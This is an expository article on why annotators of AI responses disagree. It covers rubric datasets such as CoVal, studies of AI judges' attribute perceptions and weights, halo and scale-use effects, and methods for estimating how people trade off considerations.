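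The criteria come in two forms. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria and their ratings, even where they conflict. CoVal-core keeps up to four criteria per prompt. To produce it, a language model and human reviewers reworded each criterion as something to do or avoid, so that every weight was positive. They then merged criteria that said the same thing and chose the highest-rated ones that were compatible with each other.

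A response earns its CoVal-full score from the criteria it satisfies:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k\,\in\,S(y)} \bar r_k \, n_k^{1/4}$$

Here $S(y)$ is the set of criteria that response $y$ satisfies, $\bar r_k$ is the mean rating of criterion $k$, $n_k$ is the number of people who rated it, and $M$ is the highest achievable total. The fourth root gives only a little more influence to criteria with more ratings. A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average contributes $5 \times 2 = 10$ before the division by $M$, and so does one that a single participant wrote and rated at 10.

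*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) also points out that when criteria in a long list overlap, adding them up credits the same quality more than once. In the full list for the basic-income prompt, four differently worded criteria give credit for evidence or examples from places that have tried the policy. CoVal-core avoids this by merging duplicates, and its score is the share of criteria that a response satisfies.

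### Three patterns in one prompt

In one CoVal prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. The table shows three criteria from the prompt's full list, slightly shortened. The ratings are invented.

| Criterion | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage advertising jobs for men only | −9 | none | none | none | −9 |
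| Keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone | +8 | +7 | −7 | −8 | 0 |
| Warn about the legal risks | +10 | +9 | +3 | +2 | +6 |

Only the first person raised men-only advertising. The other three would probably object to it too if asked, but their blanks in the table could mean either that they didn't think of the criterion or that they considered and rejected it.

All four people count tone, but in opposite directions, so reminding them of it would not bring them to agree. Wording the criterion more clearly might, because someone who rates neutrality at −8 may want the assistant to tell the manager that discrimination is wrong, and might be content if it did so calmly. The mean rating of zero hides this disagreement. In the scoring formula, a criterion that splits people evenly contributes nothing, as if nobody cared about it.

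The annotators all agree on the direction of the legal warning's effect but differ on its strength. They may have different trade-off weights, or the first two may use the ends of the scale more freely, and we can't tell which from ratings alone.

Hitzig and colleagues show only whether each mean rating for the actual prompt was positive or negative. Both "State a clear moral objection" and the request for a neutral tone came out positive. Perhaps most participants wanted a calm objection, or perhaps one group wanted an objection, another wanted neutrality, and each group's support outweighed the other's opposition. The dataset includes the individual ratings, which could distinguish these possibilities, but nobody seems to have published such an analysis. A later reuse of the data, *coval ha*, uses the rankings instead. It converts them into pairs and discards ties and neighbouring ranks,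 which makes the training data cleaner but removes the close calls. If someone ranks A first, B second, and C and D joint last, it keeps only the preferences for A over C and A over D.

### What CoVal can't distinguish

The researchers never showed one participant's written-in criteria to the others, so only the person who wrote each one rated it. A prompt in CoVal-full has 15.4 criteria on average, and at most six of them are prepared ones, which leaves about nine with a single rating. A zero on a prepared criterion means that someone saw it and didn't care about it. For written-in criteria, we can't tell whether the other participants would have agreed, objected or not cared. Writing criteria was also optional, so a blank may mean only that someone skipped the step. A second round in which everyone rated the merged criteria would have filled most of these gaps, but it would have more than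 doubled the number of ratings per prompt.

The core rubric has a different limitation, which is that removing conflicting criteria also removes much of the disagreement. For the hiring prompt, it keeps the legal warning, the challenge to sexist stereotypes, the business case for women leaders and the objection to men-only advertising. It omits both the moral objection and the neutral tone, so it no longer covers whether the assistant should pass judgement on the manager. The core has only four places, so these two criteria may have been left out because their ratings were lower, rather than because they conflicted. But the objection to men-only advertising began as a written-in criterion with one rating. When only its author has rated a criterion, that rating is the average, which may have helped this one into the core.

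Hitzig and colleagues tested both rubrics on new responses with 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before and 297 were newcomers from 31 countries. For each of 140 prompts, a language model rewrote the crowd's favourite response in two ways. In one rewrite, it incorporated up to three criteria from the full rubric. In the other, it made the same number of revisions but only to improve general helpfulness and clarity, which controls for the effect of extra polish. Participants then ranked the original and the two rewrites.

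Participants preferred the response with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. This held for both rubrics and for both new and returning participants. The highest possible rate is below 100% because no single score can match people who disagree with one another. If every pair split participants 70 to 30, even a perfect score would match only 70% of their choices. The full rubric agreed with the crowd's average ranking on 75% of pairs, and the core rubric on 76%.

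The two rubrics also ordered about 90% of pairs the same way. Dropping the conflicting criteria therefore barely reduced accuracy in predicting the crowd's average ranking, and validating against that average can't show how much of the disagreement was lost.

When criteria are explicit, people can still check how much a disputed one affects the result. In one prompt, a parent wants to talk to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. One version of GPT-5 met all four core criteria. Another met only two, because its response neither encouraged the parent to express unconditional love nor offered a short script. If a critic who thinks the assistant shouldn't promote unconditional love as a norm deletes that criterion, the first version still leads three to two.

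### Whether stated reasons are the ones that matter

People may give reasons that had little to do with their verdict. Agreement between an annotator's scores on the criteria and their overall verdict is weak evidence that the criteria produced the verdict, because someone who has already picked a favourite can score the criteria to match. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, looked at comparisons in MultiPref where an annotator's own scores put one response ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. The annotator preferred the other response overall in only 0.6% of them. We would expect a rate this low whether annotators based their verdicts on the criteria or scored the criteria to fit their verdicts. Stated importance also needs to be checked against choices. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026), using a benchmark's official importance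 ratings as weights gave worse results than equal weights in four of ten settings.

Researchers can also infer the criteria from the verdicts. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for turning a reward model into a readable rubric. Such a rubric could reveal influences that few people would write down, such as a liking for flattery. But a reward model trained on everyone's verdicts reflects the whole pool, and it may also have learned quirks of the labelling process. Its rubric can therefore suggest considerations to ask about, but it can't show which annotators count them.

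A later choice is a better test of an individual. Suppose someone says a non-judgmental tone matters to them. Some days later, they judge ten new pairs of responses, mixed in with other items. The two responses in each pair contain the same information, but only one scolds the user. Someone indifferent to tone has only about a 1% chance of choosing the gentler response in at least nine of the ten pairs. Someone who chooses it about half the time either doesn't act on the stated reason or didn't notice the scolding, and asking them afterwards which response they found more judgmental can help tell which. The same pairs can also reveal a consideration that someone never mentioned but consistently acts on.

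CoVal's validation scored responses by the crowd's ratings, even for the 685 people who had given their own. A more direct test would score the new responses by each returning participant's own ratings and check whether those scores predict that person's ranking better than the crowd's do. If they don't, differences in people's stated criteria may have little to do with differences in their choices.

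A consistent choice between otherwise equal responses shows only that a consideration can decide the matter when nothing opposes it. To find out whether it decided the original verdict, a researcher can edit the original response and ask the annotator again. If the annotator rejected the dosing advice because it was dangerous, they should prefer a version with a lower dose and a stronger warning, or at least judge it closer to a tie with the other response. The edit must change nothing else, which is hard because a stronger warning also makes the response longer.

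## Testing whether annotators see the same qualities in a response

Two annotators who both take danger into account may still disagree about how dangerous a response is. To test for this, a researcher can ask about each quality separately from the overall verdict. The researcher should ask which response has more of the quality, not which is better in that respect, because annotators can agree that one response is longer but disagree about whether length is good.

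The researcher then compares the annotators in pairs and sorts the pairs by whether both chose the same winner. If pairs who chose different winners agree about the considerations almost as often as pairs who chose the same one, differences in perception probably explain little of the dispute. If agreement on one consideration is much lower among pairs who chose different winners, that consideration deserves a closer look.

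Asking annotators only which response has more of a quality can miss differences in how much of it they see. In the dosing example, all ten annotators would say that the dosing advice is more dangerous than the referral, even if half of them see twice as much danger in it as the others do. A full test therefore also has annotators rate how much more of the quality one response has, but those ratings depend on how each person uses the scale.

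### What 21 AI judges agreed on

In September 2026, Cao and colleagues published JudgeProfile, which applies this comparison to AI judges. They took 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets and had 21 language models pick the better response in each pair. In separate calls, they also had each model pick the response with more of a given attribute, for 87 attributes such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. They ran every attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and counted an answer only if the model picked the same response both times. The attribute questions took 182.7 million calls.

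The main comparison excludes two of the smallest models because they named whichever response came second about 80% of the time. Any two of the remaining 19 judges agreed on 91.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose the same winner, and on 85.9% when they chose different winners. Guessing would give 50%. Including the two small models lowers the second figure to 83.6%. In one example, eight judges preferred the first of two home-workout plans and 11 preferred the second. All 19 found the second plan more specific, and the 18 who answered consistently about insight all found the first more insightful.

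Cao and colleagues call this pattern hidden consensus, but the average conceals large differences between attributes. The table includes all 21 judges and shows agreement between those who chose different winners. The last column shows how often both judges gave an answer that counted.

| Attribute | Agreement when verdicts differ | Both answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% |
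| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 89.2% | 13.6% |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% |
| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% |

Judges agree much more about a response's length, which is easy to see, than about whether it is right, which takes checking. The overall average pools every answer that counted, which gives verbosity about three times the weight of factual accuracy and tilts the average towards the easy attributes. Agreement also tends to be lower on the attributes that best predict verdicts, averaging 76.8% for the most predictive quarter and 87.1% for the least predictive, although harmfulness is both predictive and widely agreed on. A dispute over factual accuracy often has a right answer, so someone should check the facts before treating it as a difference in outlook.

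The consensus also depends on which answers are counted. When two judges from the 19-judge group gave different verdicts, both gave a stable answer on only 22% of attributes. Verdicts didn't have to pass this stability test, because judges gave them in only one order. With a single reading of both verdicts and attributes on a matched set of items, judges agreed on 76.7% of verdicts and 76.5% of attributes, so the advantage for attributes vanished. When "no clear difference" was counted as a third answer, agreement beyond chance was higher for verdicts (a kappa of 0.49) than for attributes (0.43).

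The results support only the narrower claim that when two AI judges each see a clear difference on some attribute, they usually agree on its direction. They may not notice the same differences or think them equally large. The judges reported the size of each difference, but Cao and colleagues did not analyse those answers.

### From shared perceptions to different verdicts

If two judges see the same qualities and choose different winners, they may be giving those qualities different weights. Cao and colleagues estimated the weights with a logistic regression that predicts each judge's verdicts from that judge's attribute answers. The regression uses the weighted sum from the dosing example, except that each perceived difference can only be +1, −1 or 0. The fitted models predict about 82% of verdicts.

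To check that the weights were more than noise, the researchers estimated them twice for each judge, from separate halves of the data. The agreement between the two estimates, called split-half reliability, ranged from 0.911 to 0.986 after a standard correction for using half the data. Different judges' weights correlated at only 0.609 on average. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, estimation noise would have lowered that correlation only to about 0.94. One Gemma model weighted following instructions above correctness, and an older one weighted empathy above correctness.

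Differences in perception might still be affecting these weights, so the researchers replaced each judge's answer on each attribute with the majority's and estimated the weights again. The correlation between judges was 0.575, and the predictions were almost as accurate as before. This control is weaker than it looks, because a judge that often misreads accuracy will seem to give accuracy little weight when the model uses other judges' readings, which predict that judge's verdicts poorly. But the weights also differed when the researchers used each judge's own readings, and together the two results are reasonable evidence that AI judges have different priorities.

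A more direct test used cases where two judges gave stable answers on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. They still chose different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 21.8% when they disagreed on at least one attribute. Requiring 40 shared answers lowered the 14.5% to 7.5%, perhaps partly because it selects responses that differ more clearly. The judges could be weighting the attributes differently, but the remaining disagreement could also come from differences of degree, qualities missing from the list, or noise.

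Differences in what judges perceive in a response also matter. Replacing a judge's attribute answers with another judge's lowered prediction accuracy from 82.2% to 73.9%, while replacing its weights lowered it to 79.9%. These drops don't measure how much perception and weighting each contribute to disagreement, because swapping the answers changes them on every item, while swapping the weights changes a single list of 87 numbers.

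The researchers also kept each judge's attribute answers and learned new weights from each dataset's labels. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. Much of the gain came from one dataset, where agreement rose from 65% to 94%. In its sampled pairs, the preferred response is plain and the rejected one is elaborate, so a model can learn to pick the plainer response. Without that dataset, the average gain was 4.0 points. On JudgeBench, which includes comparisons based on correctness, agreement fell by 2.4 points.

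With 256 labels per dataset, reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four models tested, but fine-tuning did better on three of them when all the training labels were used. Reweighting is therefore useful for adapting a judge when labels are scarce, and its success shows that the attribute answers contain information the judge's own verdicts don't use. The result doesn't explain why the judges disagreed. The method also doesn't transfer easily to people, because each judge's weights were estimated from tens of thousands of verdicts, and far fewer are available for each person.

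### Seven people and 21 disputed cases

Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 pairs of responses. The AI judges had disagreed on 21 of these pairs, and the other two were controls. The raters gave an overall verdict on each pair, then compared the responses on two or three attributes. On the 21 disputed pairs, they agreed on 57.6% of verdicts and 92.8% of attribute comparisons. Even raters who chose different winners agreed on 89.9% of attribute comparisons.

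This result is more convincing because raters picked a winner before judging the attributes. They could easily have favoured their winner on every attribute, which would have made raters with different winners disagree about the attributes too, but those raters mostly agreed about them.

But the researchers chose cases where the differences between the responses would be easy to inspect, and they asked about only a few of the 87 attributes each time, which makes high agreement on attributes more likely. The 92.8% figure comes from 1,015 comparisons, but these are seven people's answers about the same 21 items, so they carry much less information than 1,015 independent comparisons would. On the two controls, the raters agreed on every verdict but on only 84.7% of attributes, which shows how much the figures depend on the items. Some of the disagreement over verdicts may also come from individual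 raters being inconsistent, which a retest would have caught.

The study shows that people can see the same qualities in two responses and still choose different winners. It doesn't show how often this happens among annotators, or whether people would agree on factual accuracy, which the AI judges often disagreed about. A stronger test would use a random sample of items that people had disagreed on, with questions about the considerations those people had raised themselves.

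### When a criterion divides the annotators

Disagreement about a consideration may come from the wording of the question. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (Rair, Goupil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find troublesome criteria before anyone settles on final labels. In the study, annotators had to classify sentences from commercial documents by the kind of reason each sentence gives a buyer. Experts wrote nine yes-or-no criteria, three each for performance, user experience, and obligation or safety. Five AI models then applied every criterion to every sentence. The table shows how many models answered yes on each of three criteria for five of the sentences.

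| What the sentence is about | Perceived quality | Risk prevention | Mandatory requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A seasonal accommodation service | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shorter commutes for employees | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Recycling old IT equipment | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Data protection in an agreement | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Protecting trees from erosion | 5 | 5 | 3 |

A criterion is unstable if the votes often come close to a tie on the items where it might apply. With five annotators, the near-tie rate is

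$$\text{near-tie rate} = \frac{\text{items with 2 or 3 yes votes}}{\text{items with at least 1 yes vote}}$$

"Mandatory requirement" received at least one yes on three sentences, and two of those votes were near-ties, so its rate is 67%. "Risk prevention" also received a yes on three sentences, but all three votes were unanimous, so its rate is zero. The formula leaves out sentences where everyone said no. Otherwise, a criterion that seldom applies would look stable only because annotators agree that it is absent.

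Two criteria overlap if the same items get yes votes on both. All three sentences with a yes for risk prevention also have one for perceived quality, an overlap of 100%. Only three of the four sentences with a yes for perceived quality also have one for risk prevention, an overlap of 75%, because the sentence about commutes has nothing to do with risk. When the two percentages differ, one criterion may be a special case of the other. Overlap causes trouble when the criteria belong to different categories and the annotator must choose only one category. Perceived quality counts towards user experience, while the other two criteria count towards obligation or safety. On these three criteria alone, three of the four sentences with any yes votes belong in both categories.

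Across all 4,699 sentences, the near-tie rate was 38.2% for "mandatory requirement" and 23.3% for "perceived quality". Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted more than one. Annotators may see the same things in such a sentence and still label it differently, because the task doesn't say which category takes priority. Anyone who saw only the labels might mistake this for a difference in perception.

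Five procurement experts then each chose a single category for a sample of the sentences. They split most often between performance and user experience, on 37.5% of the sentences that fitted any category, compared with about 15% for each of the other two pairs of categories. The models' votes also overlapped most for that pair. This supports using overlap to predict where people will disagree, but there were only three pairs to compare, and the experts repeated their own earlier label only 71% to 90% of the time. The experts did not answer the nine criteria individually, so the results don't show whether people disagree about "mandatory requirement" as much as the models did.

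A near-tie doesn't show whether annotators interpret the definition differently or perceive the sentence differently. "Mandatory" could mean required by law, by contract or by practical need, and annotators who assume different meanings will split even if they understand the sentence the same way. Rair and colleagues suspect that this explains many of the near-ties. But annotators who share a definition may also disagree about whether a sentence meets it, which would produce the same split. Some annotators also say yes more readily than others. One model labeled 3.2% of sentences as containing a mandatory requirement, and another labeled 7.9%.

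To find out why annotators disagree about whether a response has a quality, a researcher can clarify the quality's definition and ask again. If annotators who can all restate the definition correctly still disagree, they probably perceive the response differently. Discussion can then show whether some of them missed something.

Rair and colleagues revised a criterion about reputation that had mixed verifiable credentials, such as awards, with a generally positive image, but the revision mostly moved the ambiguity elsewhere. The original criterion had a near-tie rate of 34.0%. A new criterion for credentials alone had a rate of 28.6%, based on only 84 sentences. Another new criterion, which combined positive image with perceived quality, had a rate of 32.0%, higher than the rate for perceived quality alone.

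The experts had more success agreeing on a rule to mark only what a sentence states. Without it, a sentence about sending more police into a city could suggest safety to one expert, well-being to another and tourism revenue to a third. Such a rule would not work for the dosing example, because judging how dangerous the advice is requires inferring what a user might do with it.

### The halo effect

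Comparing how annotators with different verdicts perceive responses works only if they judge each consideration on its merits. An annotator who likes a response may give it high marks on everything, so two annotators with different favourites can seem to perceive the responses differently. This is the halo effect, which *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces to work by Thorndike in 1920. When annotators with different verdicts disagree on a consideration such as danger, one of them may have disliked a response because it seemed more dangerous, or it may have seemed more dangerous because they already disliked it.

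Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found something like a halo effect among crowdworkers. One group scored the overall quality of AI responses and a separate group marked specific errors, so no one's error marks could be influenced by an overall score they had just given. The researchers included some responses a model had written for a different prompt. These deserved poor marks for relevance, but they were no less factual than the others, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. The crowdworkers still marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory, but not more repetitive.

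In a second experiment, the researchers had models answer in either an assertive or a cautious tone. They then checked the answers carefully themselves and compared their results with the crowdworkers' marks. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the tone was assertive. They again had trouble judging factual accuracy, and their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.64 on factual errors, compared with 0.94 on refusals, which are easy to spot.

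A researcher can check for a halo by changing something in the response that has no bearing on the consideration, then asking about the consideration again. In the dosing example, the researcher could make the response warmer but keep the same dose and warning. If annotators rate the warmer version as less dangerous, their danger ratings partly reflect how much they like the response. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) ran this kind of test on an AI annotator by adding a line saying that a famous investor or entrepreneur backed the business model. The endorsement shifted the annotations by 12 to 13 percentage points. The test also included an endorsement from an unknown person, which helps separate the effect of fame from the effect of adding a sentence.

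High correlations between scores for different qualities are weaker evidence of a halo, since a response that is good in one way is often good in others. But some correlations are too high for this to explain. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024), GPT-4 scored several qualities of a summary in one output, and its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores.

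Asking about each quality separately reduces halo. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured halo in AI essay graders as the correlation that remained between sub-scores after accounting statistically for essay quality and grader harshness. Scoring each quality in its own call cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. It is unclear whether AI graders show more halo than trained people. Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that they might, but a better-matched one suggested the opposite.

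### Different uses of the same scale

Annotators may also perceive the same thing but give it different scores. Sunkavalli had 12 AI models grade 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays on a 1,000-point scale, and the models' average grades spanned 219 points. Yet all the models' grades correlated similarly with the human grades, between 0.47 and 0.56, because correlation isn't affected by how harsh or lenient a grader is. On yes-or-no questions, the same problem appears as different thresholds for answering yes. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), people marked about 20% of the facts about a user as relevant to a prompt, while AI judges marked 40–60%.

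Suppose annotator $j$ perceives an amount $p$ of some quality and reports the rating

$$R_j = a_j + b_j\,p$$

where $a_j$ is how high the person's ratings start and $b_j$ is how far they stretch the scale. Subtracting the rating of one response from that of another removes $a_j$, so general harshness drops out, but the stretch remains. In the dosing example, the annotators who report a gap of 8 points in danger may see twice as much danger as those who report 4, or they may only use more of the scale.

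To check this, everyone can rate the danger of the same two anchor responses, one harmless and one clearly risky. Suppose the first five annotators rate them 1 and 4, and the other five rate them 1 and 7. The second group's gap is 6 points instead of 3, so they stretch the scale by a factor of two, and their 8 for the dosing advice corresponds to a 4 on the first group's scale. If both groups instead rate the anchors 1 and 4, the extra danger the second group reports is specific to the dosing advice and probably reflects what they perceive.

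When Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human grades as anchors to correct each model's average harshness, the typical error on other essays fell from 191 points to 160. With only ten anchor essays, it fell to 167. Adjusting for stretch as well brought it to 154, but that improvement was too small to be sure of. Most of the error remained because anchors can't correct disagreements about particular essays. Each consideration also needs its own anchors. In *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025), AI judges' average ratings ranged from 0.14 points below people's to 0.82 points above them on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and the attribute.

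Correcting ratings with anchors can also erase a real difference between annotators. Someone who sees twice as much danger in all medical advice as others do will also rate a medical anchor as more dangerous, so the correction will remove this difference as if it came only from how they use the scale. Anchors on another subject would help, as would a question with a concrete unit, such as how many of 1,000 users would come to harm.

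The correction can change the diagnosis without changing anyone's verdict. If the second group's 8 points of danger are corrected to 4, all ten annotators perceive the same danger, but the five in the second group still prefer the referral. If all ten also count the same considerations and see the same usefulness and respect for autonomy, the simplest remaining explanation is that the second group gives danger twice as much weight as the first.

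## Estimating how annotators trade considerations off

In the dosing example, we arrived at the double weight on danger by ruling out everything else. A researcher can also estimate weights directly, from the way one annotator decides many different pairs of responses. The annotator gives an overall verdict on each pair and then rates how much more of each consideration one response has. A logistic regression finds the weights that make the annotator's verdicts as probable as possible:

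$$P(j \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_{jk}\, d_{jk}\Big)$$

As before, $d_{jk}$ is the difference that annotator $j$ perceives on consideration $k$, and $\beta_{jk}$ is the fitted weight. JudgeProfile used the same method for AI judges.

The overall size of the fitted weights depends on how consistent the annotator is. Suppose two annotators both give danger twice the weight of usefulness, but one answers less consistently. The regression might return 1 for usefulness and −2 for danger for the more consistent annotator, and 0.5 and −1 for the other. The ratio between the weights is the same for both, so researchers should compare annotators by their ratios.

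Differences in how people use the rating scales distort the ratios too, so the researcher should first correct the ratings with anchors. The weights will also mean little if annotators adjust their ratings to fit their verdicts.

### Which pairs reveal a weight

Suppose an annotator considers only usefulness and danger, and gives usefulness a weight of 1. The table shows what we could learn about the weight on danger from four pairs.

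| Pair | First response is more useful by | First response is more dangerous by | Annotator picks it if danger's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | anything above zero |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | below 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | below 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | below 2.5 |

Pair 1 doesn't help estimate how much weight an annotator gives danger relative to usefulness, because its first response is both more useful and safer. In the other pairs, the more useful response is also more dangerous, so each choice sets a limit on that weight. An annotator who picks the first response in pair 4 and the second in pairs 2 and 3 gives danger between 1.5 and 2.5 times the weight of usefulness. Annotators make mistakes, so a researcher needs several pairs near each limit. The considerations must also vary independently. If the more useful response is always the longer one, the researcher can't tell whether the annotator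 is rewarding usefulness or length, however many choices they collect.

Ordinary preference data contains few conflicts between considerations. Pan and colleagues looked for such conflicts in the earlier judgements of 80 MultiPref raters, who had compared responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Each rater had judged at least 50 pairs. The researchers took up to eight conflicts from each rater but got only 225 in total, an average of fewer than three per rater.

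Using up to four conflicts per rater, the researchers found weights that fitted the verdicts of 78 raters. No weighted sum fitted the other two. Two or three verdicts don't fix a person's weights exactly, but the limits from these conflicts were tight enough to predict a winner in 110 later ones. Raters had a preference in 106 of these, and it went against the prediction in 16 (15%). By comparison, predictions failed only 0.7% of the time when one response was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none.

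Conflicts are also the hardest pairs for people to decide. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) re-examined interviews in which 20 people talked through choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen of them showed signs of indecision at least once, such as hedging or going back and forth. One said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." If a form forces undecided people to choose, they may answer at random or fall back on a simple rule, and the regression will treat their answers like any others.

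In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their weights. Offering separate options for "no real difference" and "too torn to say" helps, because learning that an annotator is torn between two large considerations that nearly cancel out gives much more information about the ratio of their weights than learning that the annotator sees no difference.

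### Conflicts among 21 principles

Considerations can also come from a published list. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often a list of principles settles which response is better, and which principles people favour when it doesn't. They used 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier project that drew on the public's views. They had GPT-4o apply each principle separately to pairs of responses that people had already labelled, choosing either response or neither. The pairs came from two datasets, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and PKU-SafeRLHF (PKU).

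The principles are in consensus on a pair if at least one favours one response and none favours the other. They conflict if at least one principle favours each response, and they are indifferent if no principle favours either. The principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs, and only those pairs provide evidence about priorities among them.

To measure priorities, Buyl and colleagues calculate the supremacy of one principle, $c$, over another, $c'$:

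$$\text{PS}_{c>c'} = \frac{\text{conflicts between } c \text{ and } c' \text{ where the verdict agrees with } c}{\text{all conflicts between } c \text{ and } c' \text{ with a verdict for either response}}$$

They then give each principle a single priority score, $w_c$, in the way that chess ratings summarise the results of many games. The scores are those that best satisfy

$$\text{PS}_{c>c'} \approx \sigma(w_c - w_{c'})$$

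across all pairs of principles, with more influence for pairs that conflict often. If caution and helpfulness conflict 12 times and the verdict agrees with caution nine times, the supremacy of caution is 0.75. On its own, that result would put caution's priority 1.1 points above that of helpfulness.

Judging by their verdicts, annotators in HH gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came near the bottom, which is unsurprising in data collected to make an assistant less harmful. Reward models that the researchers trained on each dataset learned similar priorities, ranking 14–21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human verdicts. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no such training, reversed 22–37% of pairs.

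A principle can have high supremacy without influencing any annotator's choice. If three safety principles conflict with "be helpful" on the same pair of responses and the annotator picks the safer one, all three count as winning, even if only one affected the choice. A regression that includes every principle can separate their effects, as long as the principles sometimes favor different responses.

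The scores also combine the labels of everyone who annotated a dataset, as if they were one annotator. A supremacy of 0.5 could mean that each person favours each principle half the time, or that half the people always favour one principle and half always favour the other. A study of disagreement would need to calculate supremacy separately for each annotator.

### Verdicts that go against a consensus

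Buyl and colleagues call a verdict arbitrary if it goes against a consensus of the principles. By this definition, 28.9% of human verdicts on consensus pairs were arbitrary in HH and 14.4% in PKU. The researchers take this as evidence that annotators often don't judge in a principled way, but a verdict can go against the consensus for several other reasons.

Ordinary slips could explain many of the labels that go against a consensus. The three-day retest described earlier suggests that people misreport about 15% of strong preferences and 29% of slight ones, so annotators who agreed with every consensus could still label against it at about those rates. The retest involved only ten people and a different task, so the match with Buyl and colleagues' figures may be a coincidence, but it shows that slips can be common enough to produce figures like theirs.

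The annotator may also have perceived the responses differently from GPT-4o. As described earlier, MultiPref raters hardly ever went against their own scores on the criteria, although some may have adjusted those scores to fit their verdicts. But when Pan and colleagues checked the same 2,707 verdicts against the average scores of the other three raters, 28.8% went against the response those scores favoured. Comparing each rater with a single other rater gave a similar result. Over a quarter of these verdicts would therefore look arbitrary if we judged them by other people's perceptions of the responses.

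PKU's annotators also judged which response was more helpful. "Be helpful" is one of the 21 principles, so when the consensus favored one response, GPT-4o had not found the other more helpful. Yet annotators chose the other as more helpful in 20.0% of consensus cases. Apart from slips, they must have seen a difference in helpfulness that GPT-4o missed, or meant something else by "helpful". GPT-4o's own verdicts went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but the consensus was based on its own perceptions.

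Razeghi (2026) argues in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* that principles need interpreting before anyone can weigh them. "Avoid harm" might count against giving someone a dose, or against leaving them in pain without an answer, and a verdict doesn't record which reading the annotator used. Razeghi would describe many verdicts against a consensus as misreadings of the principles, but GPT-4o could equally be the one misreading them. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that even "reject cruelty" can take judgement to apply.

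Finally, the annotator may have counted a consideration that isn't on the list, such as warmth or brevity. Even a list that predicts verdicts well may be incomplete. In *SpeechCritic* (2026), a model based on people's judgements of five qualities of speech predicted the majority's overall preference with 92.1% accuracy, but the paper cautions that this doesn't show the five qualities are the only ones that matter. A missing consideration is hard to notice if it usually favours the same response as the listed ones.

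Researchers can check all of these explanations with the annotator. They should call a verdict arbitrary only if the annotator shares GPT-4o's reading of the responses, can't name another consideration, and gives a different answer on a retest.

### Seven readers and 60 pairs of stories

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) is a small example of estimating weights for individuals. Seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories by AI models. For each pair, they chose which story was more authentic, empathetic, engaging, emotionally provoking and complex, and which they preferred overall, with no ties allowed. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each reader's verdicts.

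The fitted weights differed between readers. Two relied relatively heavily on engagement and authenticity, while two others gave high weights to many of the qualities. The readers' overall verdicts agreed little more than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.038), and the paper suggests that the different weights are a plausible reason.

But the readers barely agreed about the qualities either. Pairs of readers chose the same story as more authentic 52.5% of the time and as more complex 52.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who disagree about which story is more authentic will often prefer different stories even if they give each quality the same weight. The regressions may have found real differences in weights, but differences in how readers perceived the stories probably account for much of the disagreement.

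Sixty verdicts are also few for estimating five weights, and the paper calls its groupings of readers exploratory. The readers judged each pair only once, so it's unclear whether their weights would have been the same a month later. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gives some reason to doubt that they would. It asked people in several sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney, and models fitted to different sessions made significantly different predictions.

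### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Asking people for their weights would be much quicker than estimating them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) tests how well stated priorities match behaviour in PRISM. Participants first rated how important attributes such as factuality, safety and creativity were to them. In each conversation, up to four models answered the participant's opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers seven attributes, 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses from 21 models.

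If people's stated priorities are accurate, those who say safety matters more to them should reward safer responses more. Whether they did depended on how the researchers measured each attribute. The table shows how many rating points stated importance added to the weight people gave an attribute, averaged over the seven attributes.

| How the researchers measured an attribute | Effect of stated importance |
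|---|---|
| One feature of the text, such as cautionary phrases for safety | 0.08 |
| Twelve text features, combined to predict how people perceive the attribute | 0.42 |
| Other participants' opinions of the model that wrote the response | 0.93 |

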